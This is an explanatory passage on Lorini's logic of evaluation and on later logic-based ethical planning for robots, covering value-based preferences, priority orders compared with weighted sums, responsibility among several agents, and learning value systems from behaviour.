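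Lorini notes that counting makes sense only if all values have the same weight. He proposes giving them different weights or priorities, and *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* takes up priorities. If Mary gave "not both" priority over her other values, she could at least rule out inviting both, which she can't do under inclusion even though the embarrassment is the reason for her dilemma.

### Rational choice

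Lorini connects the ranking to decisions by grouping an agent's best worlds into candidate choices. Worlds that the agent finds equally good go in the same candidate choice, and incomparable worlds go in different ones. The agent "can rationally choose that p" if p is true in every world of at least one candidate choice.

Mary has three candidate choices under the inclusion rule, each containing one world. She can rationally choose that Ann comes or, by inviting only Bob, that Ann stays away, but she cannot rationally choose to invite neither. Van Benthem and colleagues treat conflicting evidence more cautiously. Their agent believes only what holds on every maximal consistent way of combining the evidence, whereas Mary may act on any one way of satisfying her values.

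Applying the same definition to the counting rule gives an odd result. Mary's three best worlds now tie, so they form a single candidate choice, and the only thing true in all three is that at least one of her friends comes. Mary can therefore rationally choose that at least one friend comes, but she can rationally choose neither that Ann comes nor that Bob comes, although she would be equally happy with either.

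In the formal language, "the agent can rationally choose that p" abbreviates a longer formula, which is true if the agent considers possible some world where both p and [⪯]p hold. Lorini states that this formula is equivalent to the definition by candidate choices. They are equivalent if the agent has finitely many values. With infinitely many, there could be an endless series of better and better worlds, so the agent would have no best world and therefore no candidate choice, but the formula could still be true.

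### Values that the agent cannot satisfy

Lorini considers two restrictions on values. Value realism requires each value to hold at some world in the agent's information set. Value consistency requires some world in the information set to satisfy all the values together, so that the agent has at least one ideal world. Consistency implies realism, but not the other way round. Mary's original three values are realistic but not consistent, since she can satisfy any one of them but not all three.

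The basic logic imposes neither restriction, so it allows for a committed pacifist who knows that human conflict is unavoidable. Following the cognitive scientists Cristiano Castelfranchi and Fabio Paglieri, Lorini holds that such unrealistic values do not influence the agent's preferences.

Adding a value that no world in an agent's information set satisfies leaves the ranking of those worlds unchanged, but it can leave the agent with no ideal worlds. Suppose Mary's only values are "Ann comes" and "not both", so that inviting only Ann is ideal. Now add the value "Carol comes", when Mary knows that Carol is abroad. Inviting only Ann is still the best she can do, but no world in her information set satisfies all three values, so her set of ideal worlds is empty. An agent designed to look for the best available world would choose as before, while one designed to look for an ideal world would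 find none.

Unattainable values also cause a problem when combined with the rule about equivalent sentences. Any sentence an agent knows to be false is true in no world of her information set, so all such sentences count as equivalent. The pacifist who values a world without conflict, and knows it to be impossible, therefore also values every other state of affairs that she knows not to obtain. If she knows that some countries are at peace, she values every country being at war. Value realism prevents this, but not the opposite problem, in which an agent who values something she already knows to be true thereby values everything she knows. These extra values do not affect the ranking, but they make V a poor record of what an agent cares about.

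### Two robots and a charger

Lorini's main worked example assumes value consistency. Two robots are collecting objects in a room, and an obstacle blocks the way to the battery charger. Each robot can remove the obstacle or leave the job to the other. Each has two values, to keep its own battery charged and not to exploit the other robot. Each also knows the following:

- A world where its own battery is charged and it does not exploit the other is ideal for it.
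- Neither robot can charge unless the way is clear, and the way is clear only if at least one of them removes the obstacle.
- If one robot removes the obstacle and the other doesn't, the idle robot exploits the one that did the work.

Value consistency guarantees that at least one world is ideal for robot 1. At any such world its battery is charged, so the way is clear and at least one robot removed the obstacle. If robot 1 had not helped, robot 2 would have done the work alone and robot 1 would have exploited it, contrary to robot 1's values. So robot 1 removes the obstacle at every one of its ideal worlds. Under value consistency, the set of ideal worlds is an agent's only candidate choice, so robot 1 can rationally choose to remove the obstacle but not to leave it.

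The same argument works for robot 2, but only after correcting a misprint. Let c₁ mean that robot 1 charges its battery and e₁ that robot 2 exploits robot 1, and similarly for c₂ and e₂. The printed formula for the robots' values is

V₁c₁ ∧ V₂c₂ ∧ V₁¬e₂ ∧ V₁¬e₁.

The last part should be V₂¬e₁, meaning that robot 2 values not exploiting robot 1. In the printed version, robot 2 may have no objection to exploitation, and a world where robot 1 does all the work could be ideal for it.

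With the correction, both robots rationally choose to remove the obstacle. If each knows all these facts about both of them, each can also work out what the other will choose. But neither needs to predict the other's choice to make its own, unlike Alice in the guilt model. Robot 1 objects to exploiting robot 2 but not to being exploited, so it removes the obstacle even if it expects robot 2 to do nothing.

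The misprint also shows a limit of the choice operator, which covers what an agent should hope for as well as what it should do. In the printed version, one of robot 1's values is that robot 2 not exploit it. Both robots then remove the obstacle at all of robot 1's ideal worlds, so robot 1 can "rationally choose" that robot 2 removes it, although robot 1 has no power to make this happen. Lorini plans to compare the operator with the logic of "seeing to it that", whose models include the choices available to each agent.

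### Can the logic express that values determine preferences?

Lorini gives a list of axioms and proves that it is sound and complete, meaning that a formula follows from the axioms exactly when it is true at every world of every model. The result also holds for the versions with value realism and value consistency, and for the basic logic with value expansion. The proof for value expansion works by rewriting formulas about a change in values as equivalent formulas that don't mention the change. For instance, "after the agent adopts the value that p, this world is ideal" is equivalent to "this world is ideal and p is true".

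To prove completeness, Lorini uses a looser kind of model called a quasi-model. In a quasi-model, a world that ranks at least as high as another must still satisfy every value the other satisfies, but satisfying them all no longer guarantees that ranking. For example, Mary might not rank inviting only Ann above inviting neither, even though it satisfies more of her values.

By Theorem 5.2, a formula that is true somewhere in a quasi-model is also true somewhere in an ordinary model, so any formula that holds in all ordinary models also holds in all quasi-models. The two differ only in that values must fully determine preferences in an ordinary model, so the language cannot express this condition.

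The proof adds values to a quasi-model to explain its missing preferences. It first makes two copies of every world, with the same formulas true at both, and then adds values that hold at one copy but not the other. No formula can describe such a value, so adding it doesn't change which formulas are true. Van Benthem and colleagues had proved a similar result about evidence. Some of their models compute plausibility directly from the evidence, while others only require it to fit the evidence. They showed that every model of the second kind is a simplified image of a model of the first kind.

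Given Mary's three values, the axioms imply that inviting only Bob is not at least as good as inviting only Ann, because it violates a value that inviting only Ann satisfies. They do not imply that inviting only Ann is better than inviting neither, because Mary might have another, unstated value that favours inviting no one. Within a model, the list of values is fixed, so the values fully determine the agent's preferences. Someone with only a partial description of the agent can mostly conclude only which worlds are not at least as good as others.

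Ideal worlds are the exception, because they are at least as good as every other world in the information set. The robot example therefore needs the premise that a charged battery without exploitation is ideal, which guarantees that no hidden value is at stake there. Mary has no ideal world, so her example can't use such a premise.

### How hard is the logic to compute with?

Lorini left open how hard it is for a computer to decide whether a formula is satisfiable, that is, true at some world of some model. The conjecture is that the problem is EXPTIME-complete, which would place it among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. The question still appears to be open. *A Computationally Grounded Framework for Cognitive Attitudes* (2024) studies a different logic, in which an agent's attitudes come from an explicit base of beliefs.

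Lorini regards half of the conjecture as certain: the problem is at least as hard as any in EXPTIME. He argues that K covers every world that [⪯] can reach, and so acts as a universal modality, an operator that ranges over all worlds. *The Price of Universality* (Hemaspaandra 1996) showed that adding a universal modality to a logic with several independent modalities makes it this hard, apart from a number of special cases.

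The argument has a gap because each agent's K covers only that agent's own ranking, so no operator is universal over two independent rankings. With a single agent, K and [⪯] together amount to the standard logic S4 with a universal modality. Kontchakov, Pratt-Hartmann and colleagues (2010), in *Spatial logics with connectedness predicates*, give its complexity as PSPACE-complete, which most computer scientists believe is easier than EXPTIME-complete. The V operator or the interaction between agents may still make the problem EXPTIME-hard, but that would need a separate proof.

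Ranking a given list of worlds is much simpler, since a program only has to compare the values they satisfy, pair by pair. But the list grows quickly with the number of decisions. With two invitations to decide on, Mary has four worlds to compare, and with twenty invitations she would have more than a million.

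## Values as instructions for planning robots

The number of alternatives grows just as quickly for a robot that plans several steps ahead. In 2022, Lorini, Umberto Grandi, Timothy Parker and the roboticist Rachid Alami adapted the idea of evaluation to robot planning in *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*. Their robot ranks its plans by its values, which have an order of priority.

### Values about courses of events

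The framework describes a situation by the facts true in it, and an action theory specifies how each action changes those facts. Given a starting situation, a plan produces exactly one history, a sequence of situations and actions.

A value is a formula about a whole history, written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Gp means that p is true from now on, and Fp means that p is true now or at some later point. "Never do anything dangerous" becomes G¬dangerous, and "eventually reach the destination" becomes F destination. LTL can also express more complicated rules, such as "when the weather is cold, close outside doors straight after opening them".

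A history ends when the plan ends, so "never" only means "at no point during the plan". If a robot's last action is to park in front of a fire exit, and this causes harm an hour later, the plan still satisfies "never cause harm". To prevent this, the designer has to make the robot plan further ahead or treat a blocked exit as a harm in itself.

The robot's value base is a list of sets of values in order of priority. To compare two plans, the robot starts with the most important set. If both plans satisfy the same values in that set, it moves to the next one, until it finds a difference. It judges the difference by one of the two criteria from the logic of evaluation, inclusion or counting.

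Whether lower levels matter can depend on the criterion. Suppose the top level contains "keep the corridor clear" and "stay out of the ward", and one plan satisfies only the first value and another only the second. Under inclusion the plans are incomparable, however much better one of them does at lower levels. Counting treats them as tied at the top, so the comparison moves to the lower levels, which makes counting more useful to a robot that has to act.

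### When no plan satisfies every value

In this framework, a moral conflict is a case where no plan, however long, satisfies all the values. The term applies even if some of the values have nothing to do with morality. Mary's party, where no world satisfies all three of her values, would count as a moral conflict.

Some conflicts depend on the starting situation and disappear if, say, nobody is standing in the robot's way. Others arise in every starting situation because of what the robot's actions can do. A third group is purely logical, such as wanting a door always open and eventually closed. Logical conflicts are mistakes in the instructions, which a designer would want to find before switching the robot on.

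A robot in a moral conflict could set aside some values and satisfy as many others as it can. Suppose, however, that its values are "do not kill humans" and "do not leave the door open", and it can satisfy only one. Neither choice is then better, whether the satisfied values are compared by set inclusion or by number. The authors introduce priority levels to avoid this result. If the rule against killing has higher priority, the robot leaves the door open.

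### The blocked hospital robot

The main example in the 2022 paper is a robot that delivers blood in a hospital and finds people blocking its way. It can ask them to move and then wait until they do, which delays it. It can also sound an air horn, which clears the way without delay but annoys people and is dangerous near the operating theatre.

The robot's most important value is never to do anything dangerous, and its second is never to annoy anyone. Its two desires are to reach its destination and to do so without delay. The degree of morality, μ (mu), is the position of these desires in the priority order. Since there are two levels of values, the desires can come first, second or third.

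Away from the theatre, both plans are safe. Asking annoys nobody but makes the robot late, so it satisfies only one of the robot's two desires. Sounding the horn satisfies both desires but annoys people. The choice therefore depends on whether politeness ranks above the desires.

| μ | Order of priority | Away from the theatre | Near the theatre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Safety, politeness, desires | Ask | Ask |
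| 2 | Safety, desires, politeness | Horn | Ask |
| 1 | Desires, safety, politeness | Horn | Horn |

The authors suggest μ = 2 for an urgent delivery to an ongoing operation. At μ = 1 the robot would sound its horn beside the operating theatre to save time, so they restrict μ to 2 or 3.

Describing this as lowering the robot's morality is odd, because a patient's life may depend on the blood and most people would call prompt delivery a moral matter. The designer could instead leave the desires in last place and add the value "if the delivery is urgent, arrive without delay" between safety and politeness. The robot would then make the same choices as in the table, sounding the horn only for urgent deliveries away from the theatre. Nobody would have to adjust μ for each delivery, though someone would still have to tell the robot which deliveries are urgent.

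### Strict priority or a weighted sum

Lorini's earlier models use moral sensitivity, m, to weigh desires against values, so a strong enough desire can outweigh them. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) includes a similar method for robots, which assigns each fact a utility and evaluates a plan by adding up the utilities of the facts that are true at the end.

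Suppose the hospital robot added up points, with 10 for safety, 3 for politeness, 4 for arriving and 6 for arriving without delay. Near the theatre, asking scores 10 + 3 + 4 = 17 and the horn scores 4 + 6 = 10. If an emergency raises the value of punctuality from 6 to 14, the horn scores 18 and the robot uses it. Under strict priority with μ at 2 or 3, the robot would not use the horn there, however urgent the task. The planning papers use strict priority so that many minor values, such as politeness, can never add up to outweigh safety.

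Weights can produce the same choices as a strict priority order if the gaps between them are large enough. With 6 points for safety, 3 for politeness and 1 for each desire, the robot always chooses as it does at μ = 3. But a dozen additional minor desires, all favouring the horn, would outweigh safety unless the designer recalculated the weights, whereas a priority order would not need to change.

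The drawback of strict priority is that a trivial gain at a high level outweighs any gain lower down. At μ = 3, the robot would delay blood for a dying patient to avoid annoying one visitor. Uncertainty makes this worse. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) defends strict priority with the example of a robot that may not fetch coffee by car if doing so breaks the rule "don't kill". But every car journey carries a small risk of killing someone, and a robot that had to minimise this risk first would never drive. The designer could tell it to ignore risks below some threshold, but would then have to decide how much risk a cup of coffee is worth. The paper accepts that strict priority is much harder to apply when instructions are vague and outcomes uncertain, and calls for the system to have a way of moving to a safe state in such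 cases.

### Finding a plan and explaining it

Comparing two given plans is in P, so a computer can do it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The program works out each plan's history and checks which values the history satisfies.

Finding the best plan is much harder. Detecting a moral conflict and testing whether a better plan exists within a given length are both PSPACE-complete. A computer can solve such problems with a moderate amount of memory, but all known methods take exponential time in the worst case. A robot with four actions has about a million plans of ten steps and about a trillion of twenty. Ordinary planning with a single goal is also PSPACE-complete, so adding values doesn't put the problem in a harder complexity class.

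The authors expect that a robot will often be unable to guarantee that no other plan beats the one it has found. This weakens the protection that strict priority offers. Safety comes first only among the plans the robot has compared, so a robot that stops searching early may choose a dangerous plan even though a safe one exists.

They also claim that the robot's choices are easy to explain, since one value or set of values always decides between two plans. The blocked robot could report that it asked because the horn would have annoyed people, and that avoiding annoyance ranks above punctuality. This is clearer than reporting a score of 17 against 10. But "always" is too strong, because plans can tie, and under inclusion they can be incomparable. Under counting, the explanation may be only that one plan satisfied three values and the other satisfied two. They limit the claim to comparisons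 with a particular alternative, and agree that it is hard to explain briefly why a plan was the best of all.

The 2022 framework covers one robot in a known environment that only the robot changes. Its actions have certain and immediate effects, so people always move when the hospital robot asks. Values are either satisfied or violated, which suits some values badly, as the paper acknowledges. A robot that has annoyed one person has already violated "never annoy anyone", so annoying twenty more adds no further violation. The same problem is far more serious for "never do anything dangerous". A designer can reduce it by dividing a value into steps, as the example does with "arrive" and "arrive without delay".

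Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024), in *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, handle degrees with thresholds. Their agent has a minimum standard for each value and accepts a state of affairs only if it meets every standard, so doing well on one value cannot compensate for falling short on another. For instance, an agent with high standards of taste turns down a mediocre cup of coffee. The agent settles for what is good enough and does not look for the best.

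### Planning alongside other agents

In *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* (2023), Grandi, Lorini and Parker extended the framework to several agents who share one value base. Their example is Rob, a childcare robot with toys to share between Adam and Beth. The most important values are that each child ends up with at least one toy. Property ranks next and forbids taking a toy from someone else. Equality ranks last and requires the children to have the same number of toys.

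With two toys, Rob gives one to each child and satisfies all three values. With one toy, the values conflict, and the best plan is to give it to either child. If the order changes so that equality comes first and having a toy comes last, Rob keeps the toy and neither child gets one. Few parents would want that plan, even though each of the three values is reasonable.

These examples assume a central planner who decides for everyone. An agent that plans alone doesn't know what the others will do, so it might compare its plans by their best possible outcomes, or by their worst. Either comparison can end in a tie. Whatever Rob plans, Adam could block his moves while Beth takes toys, so the worst outcome is equally bad for all his plans. If several agents could empty a bin, each agent's best outcome is the same whether or not it helps, because someone else might do it.

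Grandi and colleagues therefore add blame. An agent is passively blameworthy for a violation it could have prevented, given what the others did, and actively blameworthy for one that its own plan made unavoidable. Leaving the bin alone risks passive blame and emptying it does not, so an agent that wants to avoid blame empties it. To reach a similar result, the two robots at the charger needed an explicit value against exploiting each other.

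Working alone also makes it harder to compare plans. Comparing two individual plans by their best or worst outcomes is PSPACE-complete, because the agent has to consider everything the others might do. Checking whether a plan exposes the agent to blame is also PSPACE-complete.

In *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (2023), the same three researchers prove that an avoidable outcome will not occur if no agent's plan could make that agent responsible for it. Each agent can therefore help prevent a shared failure by checking its own plan.

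*Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2024) applies responsibility to a whole value base. In its example, a robot called Anna cleans a shopping centre where a customer, Ben, may get in her way. The paper defines regret as a set of values instead of a number. If Anna neither waters the plants nor empties the bins, but could have done only the first, her regret contains only the value of watering the plants. This resembles guilt in Lorini and Mühlenbernd's model, but needs no numerical payoffs.

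Anna may also have an excuse. Suppose she has two routes, and on either one she finishes both jobs or neither, depending on where Ben goes. If she guesses wrong, she could have done better, but her excuse is that her route would have been the better one had Ben gone elsewhere. One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well whatever the others do, and sometimes better. Parker and colleagues prove that an agent minimises the responsibility it cannot excuse if and only if it chooses a strategy that no other strategy dominates. They also prove that at least one undominated strategy minimises the worst regret, so Anna can always minimise both her inexcusable responsibility and her worst regret.

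Parker tested some of these ideas in a simulation in *Anticipating Responsibility for Plan Selection* (2023). Two agents each chose one of four actions, and a program decided at random which of four values each pair of actions satisfied. Every pairing of agent types played 100,000 rounds.

| Pairing | Average score, identical values | Average score, very different values |
|---|---|---|
| Two optimists | 33.2 | 19.0 |
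| Two pessimists | 14.6 | 15.9 |
| Two regret-minimisers | 21.9 | 20.3 |
| Central planner | 48.5 | 44.4 |

The regret-minimisers in the table considered only values that they could have satisfied together. They also did better than optimists when paired with a partner who acted at random, scoring 13.7 against 9.0 when values were identical. The central planner's lead suggests that communication between agents would help more than a better rule for agents who plan separately. But Parker scored outcomes by a weighted sum, so the simulation does not test strict priority. It also involves no robots and no plans longer than one step.

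None of these papers reports a trial on a robot. The 2022 paper describes testing the model in simple robotics scenarios as the most important next step. Parker described the responsibility model as purely theoretical in 2023, and a real-world implementation was still a future aim in the 2024 paper on Anna and Ben. Later work has mostly developed the theory. In *A Proof Calculus for Ethical Reasoning* (2024), Gao, Lorini and colleagues returned to the logic of evaluation, and the online bibliography *Emiliano Lorini* lists a 2025 conference paper on responsibility in linear temporal logic.

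In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2025) consider actions with several possible results and judge a decision by how it would look in hindsight after each one. Their test case is whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it.

### Learning values from behaviour

The planning papers assume that somebody can write down the right values as formulas and rank them. Grandi and colleagues leave open whether the values come from a designer or from learning. They show how to write equality as a formula but offer no general method for other values.

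Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from people's judgments and behaviour. Their program receives the names of the relevant values, such as efficiency and sustainability. It first learns what each value means from experts' comparisons, which specify how much better one course of action is than another on that value. It then uses inverse reinforcement learning to search for the weights on the values that would explain an agent's choices.

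The method assumes that everyone understands the values in roughly the same way, that agents choose rationally, and that an agent ranks courses of action by a weighted sum. A weighted sum lets a better score on one value make up for a worse score on another, which strict priority rules out. In one example, a driver cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. The weighted totals are −5.6 and −5.4, so the driver takes the motorway, even though the city route is more efficient. If efficiency had strict priority, the driver would take the city route.

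The totals also depend on the units. If measuring time in smaller units doubled the efficiency scores and the weights stayed the same, the totals would be −9.2 and −9.6, and the city route would win. Such changes don't affect a priority order.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method in a simulated firefighting task and on a road network modelled on Shanghai's. In the firefighting task, the program recovered the agents' weights almost exactly and predicted over 99 percent of their preferences between random pairs of action sequences. On the roads, it reproduced the agents' routes but not always their weights. One simulated driver gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency. The program estimated these weights as 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45.

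The error arises because faster roads tend to use less fuel, so different weights lead to the same routes. It does no harm while that pattern holds. If a new road were fast but wasteful, a car using the learned weights might avoid it when the driver would take it. The simulated agents chose by weighted sums, as the method assumes, so the high accuracy doesn't show that people choose this way. If a person would never trade safety for speed, the program could find weights that fit every choice it had observed and still permit the trade in a new situation.

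A learned value system therefore needs checking even when its predictions are accurate, and its weights alone may be misleading. Hand-written values are easier to inspect, but the robot follows them even if the designer has left something out or ranked them badly. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) points to a possible combination, in which the values are formulas and a program learns to rank them. Hospital staff could then judge which of two deliveries went better, and the program would work out whether politeness or punctuality comes first.
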